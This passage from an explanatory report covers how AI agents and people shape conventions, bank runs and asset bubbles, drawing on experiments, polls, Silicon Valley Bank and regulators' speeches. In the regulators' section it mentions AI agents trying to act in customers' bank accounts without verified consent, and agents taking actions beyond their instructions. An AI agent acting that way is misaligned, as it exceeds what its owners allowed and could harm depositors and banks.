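The strong result for agents may not generalize. Jones and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Zeng and colleagues, also from 2026, in which neither mixed pairs nor agent pairs formed conventions, and the agent pairs became less accurate over time. The same partner gave every description in that experiment, which may have left less room for the two to adapt.

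### How agents develop a bias on their own

People don't have to supply the original bias. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 agents in a simulated group, paired them at random and asked each to choose a letter. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions. With ten letters to choose from, groups using three of the four models had agreed on one letter by round 15. Groups using the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer.

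The groups also favoured certain letters, even when single agents had no detectable preference. When agents running on Llama 3 had to choose between Q and M, all 40 groups settled on M. The researchers used a newer version, Llama 3.1, to trace how this could happen. Its first choices were also almost even. But an agent that had played M and then Q, without a match either time, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next in only 45.1%. This difference made M slightly more common, so later agents were more likely to meet it and succeed with it.

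This bias differs from the preference for geometry that agents showed in the first round in Chen and colleagues' groups. The two experiments also can't be combined to supply the missing all-agent group, because one is scored on whether letters match and the other on how similar two sentences are.

In 2025 Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that, when asked, the models assumed they were playing one opponent. For two players, a model recommends repeating the first choice that succeeds, but an agent that did this would make it harder for a whole group to agree. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents also abandoned the weaker letter after everyone had settled on it, which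 memorisation would not predict. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the bias, though training may still have had some influence.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a version of the game on other models. At first, every agent saw the list of names in the same order, and the agents seemed to agree because they shared a preference among the names, not because they influenced one another. When each agent saw the list in its own order, agents using seven of the eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long. Agents using the eighth model no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for each agent, so this result supports their finding that conventions form through interaction. It does not test their finding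 about collective bias.

### When does adapting correct a bias?

The result depends largely on whether people gain by matching the agents or by differing from them. In the traffic experiment, people who adapted to the agents took the road that the agents avoided, which spread traffic more evenly. In the description game, people earned more by matching their partners, so once most partners were agents, adapting meant adopting the agents' language, whether or not people liked it.

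People also need a way to discover that an agent is wrong. A driver on a crowded road notices the delay the same morning. The people judging faces saw the classifier's answer after each decision but not the correct answer, so they had no good way to tell whether the classifier was biased or skilled. People also learned from an accurate algorithm, so teaching them to ignore AI in general would remove that benefit along with the harm.

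Correct answers can also enter the loop on the system's side. Suppose the lender checks a random share of the reviewers' decisions and corrects them before training the next version. When the reviewers move 40% of the way, correcting more than one in six decisions stops the bias from growing indefinitely. If the lender corrected a quarter, the bias would still settle at 12 points, six times the reviewers' own bias, while correcting half would lower that to 3. If the corrections also made the training data more consistent, the system might multiply the remaining bias by less, as the classifier did.

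A few people who refuse to adapt might be enough to change what a group of agents does. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this in groups of agents that had settled on a letter as their convention, using other agents that always chose a rival letter. In human experiments, such a minority needs to make up about a quarter of the group to overturn a convention. Among agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the established letter. The same number of stubborn people might therefore correct one group of agents easily but fail to change the convention in another. If there were too few of them, the group would settle into a mixed state in which they kept failing to match everyone else.

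## Can people turn an agent's error into a bank run?

Depositors, like the agents that had to agree on a letter, do best when they act as the others do. They are better off leaving their money in the bank if the others do, but if the others are rushing to withdraw, they are better off withdrawing first. An agent's error could therefore cause a run without convincing anyone that the bank is in trouble, as long as people think that others are about to withdraw. Nobody appears to have documented a bank run caused by AI agents, so the evidence comes from theory, simulations, surveys and runs that people caused without AI agents.

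### Why people run on a sound bank

Economists usually explain runs with a model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A bank lets people withdraw their deposits at any time but invests the money in loans and other assets that take years to pay off. This works because only some depositors need cash at any moment, but it fails if too many try to withdraw at once, even when the loans are good.

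Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 and the bank invests all $10,000. The investments earn 50% if the bank holds them for two years, but return only the original money if it sells them after one. The bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and after two years it divides whatever is left among the others. If 20 people need cash early, the bank pays them $2,200. The remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, and the 80 people who waited get about $146 each.

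| People who withdraw early | Each of them gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $110 | $146 |
| 50 | $110 | $135 |
| 72 | $110 | $111 |
| 73 | $110 | $109 |
| 85 | $110 | $65 |
| 100 | $110 for the first 90, nothing for the last nine | – |

Waiting pays more than withdrawing as long as no more than 72 people withdraw, so a depositor should wait if they expect the others to be patient and withdraw if they expect a run. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, so the same bank with the same loans can prosper or collapse. The model doesn't determine which expectation people will hold, and a false rumour can be enough to change what they expect.

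The tipping point depends on how easily the bank can raise cash. If it loses 10% on assets it sells in a hurry, waiting becomes the worse choice at 55 withdrawals instead of 73. Deposit insurance makes a run less likely, because people who will get their money back whatever happens have no reason to rush. But insurance usually has a ceiling, which leaves large deposits, such as those of companies, partly exposed. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) also lists central bank loans and larger holdings of easily sold assets among the safeguards. It points out that fast withdrawals can bring a bank down before it finds other funding.

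### From an error to a run

Agents could start a run by producing false content, such as a report that a bank has frozen accounts, or by moving depositors' money themselves. Fintech Takes describes a hypothetical bank where many uninsured depositors have told their agents to minimise the risk of loss.

That instruction could make agents much quicker to leave. In the example, suppose there can be only a normal year or a full run. Waiting gains about $36 in a normal year and loses $100 on average in a run, so an agent maximising its average return should stay unless the chance of a run exceeds about 27%. An agent that cares only about avoiding losses would leave at any chance above zero, so many such agents could withdraw at once over a rumour they all considered improbable.

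Now suppose agents manage 30 of the 100 accounts and empty them all because of a false report, while 20 people withdraw because they need the cash. The remaining 50 people would still get $135 each by waiting, so the agents' error alone gives them no good reason to withdraw. But if 23 of them withdraw anyway, waiting becomes the worse choice, even for those who know the report was false.

People could reach that number without believing the report. Someone who notices the withdrawals can't easily tell that agents made a mistake, and may assume that other depositors know something. Someone who forwards the report with a sceptical comment still tells their friends that it is going around. Correcting the report is therefore harder than correcting the false report of explosions at the White House, because each depositor has to believe the correction and also expect enough others to believe it.

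According to PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*, people may pause, call the bank or wait for confirmation, while AI agents and other automated tools may carry out an instruction immediately. But the pause can make a run more likely if a worried customer spends it asking other customers what they plan to do.

### What agents do without people

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, tested how AI agents behave when the best choice depends on what other agents do. They used a simulated mutual fund, a pool of investments that people can leave by redeeming their shares for cash. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom choose whether to redeem. Redeeming always brings 1. The return from staying depends on θ, a number up to 1 that measures how strong the fund's investments are, and on *W*, the number of other investors who redeem:

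2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell 1.25 in assets to raise 1 in cash, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If θ is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do. If θ is above about 0.77, staying is better whatever they do. Between those values there are two possible outcomes, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank. When θ is 0.55, an investor who stays gets 1.10 if everyone else stays too but only 0.72 if all the others redeem. At that value, staying becomes the worse choice once 14 others redeem.

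The researchers first gave the 30 places to Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error. Each agent estimates the value of redeeming and of staying. It usually picks the option with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random. It then moves its estimate for the chosen option a tenth of the way towards the result. Training lasted 500,000 rounds. At first the return from staying was not random, and the agents learned to redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and to stay when it was above.

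The researchers then added a risk of default by having the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was unchanged, so theory predicts the same behaviour as before. But the Q-learning agents now redeemed even when the fund was so strong that staying was better whatever the others did.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would reduce an agent's estimate to 0.94 (1.6 × 0.9⁵), below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that any given five tries all end in default is only 1 in 3,125, but the agent makes a great many tries. Once its estimate is too low, it mostly redeems and rarely finds out that staying is still worthwhile. It also makes fewer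 random tries as training goes on. Its redemptions reduce what the other agents earn by staying, which lowers their estimates too.

Language-model agents behaved differently. The researchers gave the rules to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, which reasoned about the decision but did not learn from earlier rounds. A risk of default hardly affected them. They all redeemed when the fund was weak and all stayed when it was strong. When it was in between, some redeemed and some stayed, even though they had identical instructions.

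These agents disagreed because theory doesn't predict what the other investors will do in the middle range. They calculated the tipping point almost perfectly. At a strength of 0.55, their answers averaged 13.6 redemptions, and the correct answer was 13.3. But some stayed invested because they assumed the others would settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected the others to be cautious, gave each investor an even chance of redeeming, or prepared for the worst. The researchers used another language model to sort the agents' written reasoning into these groups, and that reasoning may not include everything that led to a decision.

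When each agent instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, they all redeemed if their estimate fell below a cut-off. This made them more predictable but did not prevent runs. The paper's formula gives a cut-off of about 0.57, so many agents would still leave a fund with a strength between 0.5 and 0.57, even though they would all do better if everyone stayed. In one test at a strength of 0.55, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed.

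The researchers use "fragility" to mean redemptions that conditions don't justify (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). Among the language-model agents, fragility rose as the fund's assets became more expensive to sell quickly. The same effect lowered the tipping point from 73 withdrawals to 55 in the bank example.

The results for language models seem more relevant to bank deposits, because the assistants that might manage household accounts run on such models. Q-learning is closer to the methods trading firms use. Agents are therefore less likely to withdraw en masse from a strong bank than the Q-learning result suggests. But the study used only one language model and described the fund to it neutrally. In the traffic experiment, a single warning led almost all the agents to make the same bad choice, and an alarming report about a bank might have a similar effect.

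The study also can't show whether people would enlarge a run, only how one might start among agents. Its language-model agents each decided once, all at the same time, so none could react to another's redemption. In the main version of the game, the fund could always pay everyone who redeemed, so no agent had to redeem before the others. The study compared the agents with theoretical predictions, not with people playing the same game.

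### What people say they would do

The most direct evidence on how people react to AI-made falsehoods about banks is a 2025 UK poll by Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. Newsmax's *AI Content Raises Risks of More Bank Runs* (2025) describes the material as fake news stories about customers' money being unsafe, or memes that appeared to joke about it. Of the 500 people polled, 33.6% said they were "extremely likely" to move their money after seeing such content, and another 27.2% were "somewhat likely".

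Whether a bank survives could depend on these answers. In the example, the agents and the people who needed cash had already withdrawn, and waiting would become the worse choice if another 23 of the remaining 50 people withdrew. If only the "extremely likely" group acted, about 17 would withdraw and the bank would survive. If both groups acted, about 30 would withdraw, and the rest would do better to follow them.

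But we can't tell from a poll how many people would act. Saying yes takes no effort, while moving money is inconvenient and requires another account. Respondents had also just seen the false content, whereas real customers might see it among other posts, along with a denial from the bank. Customers may react more strongly in a real run, though, if they see others withdrawing.

The study also estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. For example, 200 people could move £5,000 each, at an advertising cost of five pence per person. If only one in a hundred of them acted, the same £10 would move £10,000. According to Newsmax, the calculation used average deposits, advert prices and estimates of how many people would see the adverts. It was not based on observed transfers.

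Another reason for caution is that the report comes from a company that studies disinformation and a firm that sells communications advice. Both benefit commercially if banks take the threat seriously, and the report recommends that banks monitor social media more closely. The numbers may still be right, but independent researchers should repeat the poll before anyone relies on them. The reported percentages also don't show whether AI made the content more persuasive.

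### What people did at Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to start-ups, within 24 hours. Fintech Takes traces the run to a press release in which the bank said it had sold investments at a loss and would raise new capital. Venture capitalists encouraged the companies they had funded to withdraw their money. Many of these companies had deposits above the insurance limit, so they had more reason to hurry than a household with a few thousand dollars in the bank.

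Twitter seems to have made the run worse. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson et al., 2023) found that banks discussed more on Twitter before the run lost more of their share value during it. The effect was stronger for banks that were already vulnerable because of uninsured deposits and investment losses. Share prices are an indirect measure of depositors' behaviour, but unlike the poll, they reflect what people did with their money rather than what they said they would do.

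These findings suggest that rumours matter most when a bank already has real problems. Silicon Valley Bank had suffered losses, and its depositors were unusually well connected and mostly uninsured. A false story about a healthy bank with mainly insured customers would probably move far fewer people than the poll's 60.8%. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse is also a baseline for judging the effect of agents, since it shows that people can empty a bank in about a day without help from agents.

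### Simulated depositors

Experimenters can't start a real bank run to see how people react, so some use language models to simulate human participants. The agents in the mutual-fund game, by contrast, represented AI systems investing for themselves, not human investors.

Kazinnik (2024), in *Bank Run, Interrupted*, gave a language model different demographic characteristics and asked it how it would respond to a bank run. Its answers reproduced differences between demographic groups that earlier studies had found among real depositors. In a later version of the paper, she surveyed a representative population of simulated people. They gave their income and education, read about the run and an alarming viral tweet, and were randomly assigned one of several treatments, including an email or text from the bank, a message from the Federal Reserve, or a placebo (online appendix). They then answered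 yes or no when asked whether they would withdraw their money, and explained why.

Kazinnik compared the model's responses with human benchmarks before using it to test new messages that varied in tone, strength and content. Direct, personalised messages from the bank substantially reduced the intention to withdraw if they gave strong reassurance and included what she calls "survival clauses", presumably statements that the bank would remain in business. She then entered the estimated chances of withdrawal into a network model in which each withdrawal could lead to others.

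The comparison with people makes Kazinnik's simulation more credible. However, if the human benchmarks are also answers to hypothetical questions, even a perfect match would show only that the model can predict what people say, which is the same weakness as in the UK poll. Kazinnik also calculated the spread of withdrawals through the network from assumptions rather than observing it.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) lets simulated depositors influence one another more directly. Each depositor decides whether to withdraw and can write posts that others read, in a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023. The bank can process only a limited number of withdrawals at a time and has to sell assets at a discount when its cash runs out. The researchers checked the depositors' decisions against laboratory experiments in which people had to coordinate. This design could show how much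 posts add to a run, because the same depositors can face the same bank with or without posts.

If Kazinnik's finding holds for real depositors, banks can weaken the human part of a run by sending a reassuring email. The email would come too late to stop agents that have already moved the money, but it might persuade their owners to put it back or keep other customers from following. Agents could also read the email before they act, but wording that calms people may not have the same effect on them.

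### The regulators' warnings

In a November 2026 speech on AI and financial stability, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that agents could notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move money immediately, without customers having to order each transfer as they once did (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before banks could raise cash or regulators could step in. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* notes that his concern includes agents acting with their owners' permission.

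Barr also said that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not verify that the customers had agreed. He did not name the banks or say how often this had happened. These attempts are not evidence that agents have caused a run.

Banking Dive reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, had already raised the issue in June 2026, when he told US regulators that they were not prepared for a run by AI agents. He said Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds if its depositors had used them. His estimate of the speed is a guess, and a faster run matters mainly because it leaves less time for a rescue.

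Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a related warning about financial markets at a conference in June 2026. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that trading agents that respond in similar ways to the same trigger could amplify price swings when markets are under stress. She also noted that consumers had so far used agents mainly for recommendations and still made the payments themselves. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead them to herd.

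Barr wants banks to verify that the customer has consented to each specific action, but Breeden thinks it is probably unrealistic to involve a person in everything an agent does. The experiments on approvals described earlier support her doubts, since people allowed many actions that went beyond their instructions. Requiring consent for each transfer could still slow a run, even if most owners eventually agreed.

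### Agents that chase interest

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described a different kind of "agentic bank run" in September 2026. World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* reports his example of a household with $10,000 in the bank. The average US current account pays 0.1% interest, or $10 a year, while the best account he lists pays 5%, or $500. If every household had an agent that looked for the best rate, banks could lose much of the cheap money they lend out.

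The household gains $490 a year by moving whether or not anyone else does, so nobody has to hurry to get out before the others, and this isn't a run in Diamond and Dybvig's sense. The agents also aren't making a mistake. But other depositors may be unable to tell whether money is leaving for a better rate or out of fear. In the example with 100 accounts, the 30 withdrawals by agents would affect the bank in the same way if the agents were seeking higher interest. People who mistook those withdrawals for a sign of fear could then turn a sensible decision by agents into a run.

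### Why it may not happen soon

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that agents will soon sweep deposits out of banks: depositors tend to leave their money where it is, and agents face technical obstacles.

Banks' low deposit rates are good evidence of depositors' inertia. According to Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty*, banks have long been able to pay very little because customers find it a nuisance to move their money. Agents remove most of that nuisance, but only for people who set one up and trust it with their savings. Someone who has ignored an extra $490 a year may not bother to set up an agent either.

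Depositors' inertia may protect a bank less in a panic. Losing a deposit is a more urgent concern than earning more interest on it, and Silicon Valley Bank's depositors moved quickly once they thought their money was at risk. Inertia is therefore a good reason to doubt that agents will drain banks in normal times, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay calm when they see others withdrawing their money. Inertia is probably also stronger among insured households than among companies with large uninsured balances, whose treasurers already have staff and software to move money.

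The technical obstacles may be temporary. Plaid, which connects Meta's assistant Muse to US financial institutions, says users can view their balances and transactions through Muse. World Journal notes that Plaid's announcement did not mention transfers. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted account access by other companies' agents, and that Singapore's financial regulator has urged people not to give agents their account details. But the regulator is planning a system for verifying agents so that they can make transactions safely. Muse was downloaded more than 10 million times within about two months of its launch.

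Agents also handle little money so far. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* counts about 69,000 active agents on x402, which lets agents make payments, and describes the market as modest compared with US bank deposits. Analysts at Bank of America expect banks to offer their own agents, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. A bank could design such an agent to pause during a panic, though customers might then prefer one that worked only for them.

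An AI agent that can't move money can still contribute to a bank run by warning its owner. Suppose a million people have such assistants, which can read the news and their owners' bank balances, and a false report leads the assistants to send the same alert. Each owner has to decide whether to act on it, knowing that other customers have probably received it too. Some will ignore it, and the time people take to decide gives the bank time to respond. But if enough of them withdraw their money, they will cause a run.

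## Do markets of agents alone miss the bubbles that people create?

People may run on a sound bank because they expect others to withdraw. Similarly, they may overpay for a share because they expect someone else to pay even more for it later, as some buyers of the Moltbook tokens may have done. If AI agents always traded at sensible prices, agent-only simulations would miss these bubbles. Economists have produced bubbles with people in laboratory markets since the 1980s, so researchers can put agents in the same markets and compare. Some models keep prices close to what the asset is worth, but others overprice it more than people do.

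### An asset whose value everyone can work out

Nobody knows exactly what a real share is worth, so it is hard to prove that its price is too high. In a laboratory market, the value can be calculated because the experimenters set what each share pays. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

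Keeping 14 in cash earns 0.70 in interest per period. A share pays an average dividend of 0.70 per period and 14 at the end, so its fundamental value, meaning what its expected payments are worth, is 14 throughout. At a price of 28, the dividends bring in just 2.5% per period and the final payment is still 14, so buying a share makes sense only if another trader will soon pay more.

Yet groups of people often pay far more than the fundamental value. Smith, Suchanek and Williams described this pattern in 1988, using a market in which the value fell by a known amount each round. Prices started below the fundamental value and climbed quickly, often past the most that the remaining dividends could pay, before crashing near the end.

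A bubble is a sustained rise in price well above fundamental value. One standard measure, relative deviation, is the average gap between price and value, divided by the value. Suppose a share worth 14 trades at 14, 21, 35, 28 and 14 over five periods. The gaps are 0, 7, 21, 14 and 0, which average 8.4. Dividing by 14 gives a relative deviation of 0.6, meaning the share was overpriced by 60% on average. At its peak, it was overpriced by 150%.

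Relative deviation can hide pricing errors because underpricing in some periods cancels overpricing in others. The mean squared error avoids this by squaring each gap before averaging, which gives 137.2 in the example. Its square root, 11.7, is a typical gap in the same units as the price.

### Agents that trade

Henning and colleagues filled each market with 20 copies of one model, told them to maximise their own profit and let them keep notes from one period to the next. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. They also ran 19 markets with human participants, some recruited from Caltech students and staff and others online.

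| Traders | Mean squared error | Typical gap from the value of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 |
| People | 429.80 | 20.7 |

Even the least accurate model stayed much closer to 14 than people did. The human figure is based on the average price across the 19 markets. Averaging smooths out differences between markets, so individual markets must on average have strayed at least as far. The models also erred in different ways. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, prices in the GPT-3.5 markets kept rising without a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the fundamental value before correcting.

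Henning and colleagues report that the agents' trading strategies varied less than people's. They judged the variety within each model's markets by how much the value of traders' portfolios differed, which is an imperfect measure. When every trade takes place at 14, buyers and sellers can expect to end up equally rich, so very different strategies may lead to portfolios of similar value. In a bubble, those who sell at the top gain at the expense of those who buy. Some of the variety among people could therefore be a result of their bubbles rather than a cause.

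The researchers then put four copies of each model in the same market. Prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, but the third had a bubble that peaked lower than the average human market. Three runs are too few to say how often bubbles would form.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in nearly the same market, with 20 main rounds, and found much larger differences between them. The mean squared error ranged from 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 to 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B. The later Llama 3.3 70B had an error of only 0.05, so bubbles can disappear from a simulation when researchers switch to a newer version of the same model.

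Even Llama 3.1's typical gap of 10.7 is about half the human figure. But the human markets ran longer, and their prices could rise further because interest and dividends keep adding cash. Total cash per share starts at 25 and grows to about 90 after 20 rounds and 155 after 30. Farjam and Kirchkamp, whose experiment appears below, cite research in which more cash relative to the assets' value led to larger bubbles.

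The agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets expected recent price rises to continue. A rise of 10% in the latest period raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 6 percentage points, although the fundamental value never changed. They also traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, who in other research adjusted their portfolios only weakly when their expectations changed. People's failure to act fully on their beliefs may therefore dampen some bubbles, a protection that would be missing if agents learned the same beliefs from human writing but always acted on them.

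Operators can make bubbles larger or smaller through the instructions they give agents. When Ouyang and Sui told every agent to chase trends, or to buy overpriced shares in the hope of reselling them, bubbles grew. Instructions to focus on fundamental value made them smaller. A simulation that leaves out operators may therefore miss a human cause of bubbles, even if only agents trade in the market it models.

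### Agents that forecast

In another type of laboratory market, participants only forecast the price, and a formula turns their forecasts into trades. Six participants play advisers to pension funds for 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated a 2009 experiment of this kind with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024.

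They used two markets, both with a fundamental value of 60. In the first, high forecasts raise the price, as when optimists buy shares. Apart from a little random noise, the price is 20/21 × (average forecast + 3). In the second, high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect good prices grow too much, and the price is 20/21 × (123 − average forecast). If everyone forecasts 80, the price is about 79 in the first market and about 41 in the second. Forecasters in the second market can see at once that they were wrong, while those in the first see a price that almost matches their forecast, even though it is far above the fundamental value.

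The agents reproduced the main difference that researchers had seen between the two markets when people took part. The price swung back and forth but soon settled near 60 in the market where high forecasts lowered it, and approached 60 more slowly in the market where high forecasts raised it. The agents reproduced this difference only when their settings made their answers fairly random and let them see their reasoning from at least three earlier periods. Their forecasting strategies were still less varied than people's.

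Agents came much closer to reproducing human bubbles in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models in a market that people had played in for a 2008 study. In this market, each period's price depends on forecasts for the next period. The formula is otherwise almost the same as before, because the price is (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05, and dividing by 1.05 is the same as multiplying by 20/21.

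With this change in timing, optimistic forecasts can lead to even more optimistic ones. Suppose everyone had forecast a price of 100 for today and now forecasts 110 for tomorrow. Today's price is then 107.6, higher than anyone had forecast, which seems to justify an even higher forecast. In the earlier market, forecasts of 100 for today would have led to a price of 98.1, showing participants that they had been slightly too optimistic. The formula also set no tight limit on prices. Participants could forecast up to 1,000, and no experimenter bought the asset back at its fundamental value at the end.

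Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table shows people and some of the models.

| Participants | Relative deviation | Runs with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the peak price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 2.40 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6.17 | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
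| Qwen3-14B | 3.25 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.12 | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 1.42 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.26 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00 | 0% | – | – |

A relative deviation of 2.40 means that people's prices averaged about 204 for an asset worth 60. A market of o3-mini agents would have overstated this overpricing, and a market of Gemini 3 Flash agents would have shown none. Qwen3-14B's bubbles were fairly close in size to people's, but they formed more than twice as fast and took much longer to deflate. The human row and the rows for the OpenAI and Google models each come from only six groups, so small differences mean little.

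Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need a model of middling ability, one that can project an accelerating trend but can't work out the fundamental value and stick to it. In support of this, Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when they switched off its reasoning. This may help explain why the models of 2024 looked so steady in the earlier forecasting experiment, although the timing of the forecasts also changed.

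Whether a model produces bubbles depends partly on the market, so we can't label it as prone to bubbles or safe from them after testing it in only one. GPT-4o Mini overpriced the asset by only 26% in this forecasting market, but in Ouyang and Sui's trading market it had a mean squared error of 106, one of the largest they found.

Saxena and colleagues describe two of their models, GPT-5 Mini and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, as frontier models, or among the most advanced. Both priced the asset almost perfectly, but they are the smaller models in their families, and newer ones have come out since. Recent models can still form bubbles, as OLMo 3 Think, a small model released in late 2025, did in every run. The accuracy of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash may also not carry over to real shares. In this game, the value is a stated dividend of 3 divided by a stated interest rate of 5%, whereas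 traders are not told a real company's future dividends. Ouyang and Sui note that models have probably read descriptions of such experiments too, so a model might recognise the exercise. False commentary also misled the simulated traders described earlier, even though they had been told what the share was worth.

### Steady agents among trend followers

Markets of identical agents usually behaved the same way in every run, but mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues gave each of the six places in the market to a different model. Only two of the six models had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, yet bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

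This was possible because the steady models changed their behaviour. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting the fundamental value of 60. Forecasts earn nothing if they miss by more than 7, so it soon switched to predicting what the others would do. This earned it more than the Qwen agents, but it also made the market more volatile. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and it made the market less volatile.

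People who follow trends might have the same effect on steady agents. Suppose two people and four agents share the market, and the people forecast 120. If the agents keep forecasting 60, they dampen the people's error, and the average forecast is 80 and the price about 79. If they adopt the people's forecast, they pass most of the error on, and the price is about 117. An all-agent test would show a price of 60 in either case, because nobody in it starts a trend.

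### Do finance professionals herd more than agents?

A market can also go wrong when traders ignore what they know and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a working paper by two Federal Reserve economists, compared AI agents with 32 finance professionals who had taken part in a 2009 experiment in London. The paper defines herding as following the majority of earlier traders regardless of one's own information.

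In the experiment, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker sets the price, which starts at 50 and moves after each trade. In the simpler version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders always do best to follow their own signal. In the other version, the market maker doubts that there is any news, so the price reacts too little and copying earlier buyers can be profitable.

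The table shows how often participants would have bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one. The results for individual models come from a June 2026 presentation by Hansen and Lee.

| Participants | Price fully reflects earlier trades | Price reacts too little |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Average of four models | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 100% |
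| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38.3% | 89.5% |

The agents were less uniformly disciplined than their average suggests. In the simpler version, two of the four models followed their signals less often than the professionals did, though they mostly erred by acting on one signal and not trading on the other. None of the models herded in either version.

But the professionals rarely herded either, doing so in about 5% of decisions in the simpler version and 6% in the other. They more often refused to trade whatever their signal was, in 12.3% and 16.5% of decisions. According to the paper's introduction, professionals ignored their signals in favour of others' actions around 20% of the time. The figures in its tables for traders who would buy, or sell, whatever their signal are 19.0% and 12.0%, but these include people who traded against the majority. The experiment is therefore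 evidence that agents herd less than people, but not that professionals commonly herd.

The agents also avoided herding partly by mistake. In one case, the price was 62 and earlier traders had bought four times and sold once. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, which would be correct only if nobody had traded before. Given the earlier trades, the values were 96 and 83, so buying was better after either signal.

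Hansen and Lee told the agents whenever herding would be profitable. The agents then herded in 47.4% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. Trading firms can't give their agents such exact instructions, because nobody tells the firms when the crowd is right. But firms have a financial reason to train agents to learn from other traders, and those agents could herd more than the ones in the experiment.

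All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the June 2026 presentation added no newer ones. The agents' good sense also depended on how the signals were presented. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the agents followed their signals properly only 50.8% of the time, compared with 98.5% when the colours had their usual meanings. In a quarter of their decisions, they did the opposite of what the signals implied.

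### People who expect algorithms

The comparisons so far are between markets of people and markets of agents, so they can't show how people behave when they share a market with agents, or merely think they do. *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) isolated the effect of that belief by letting some traders think an algorithm might be present when none was.

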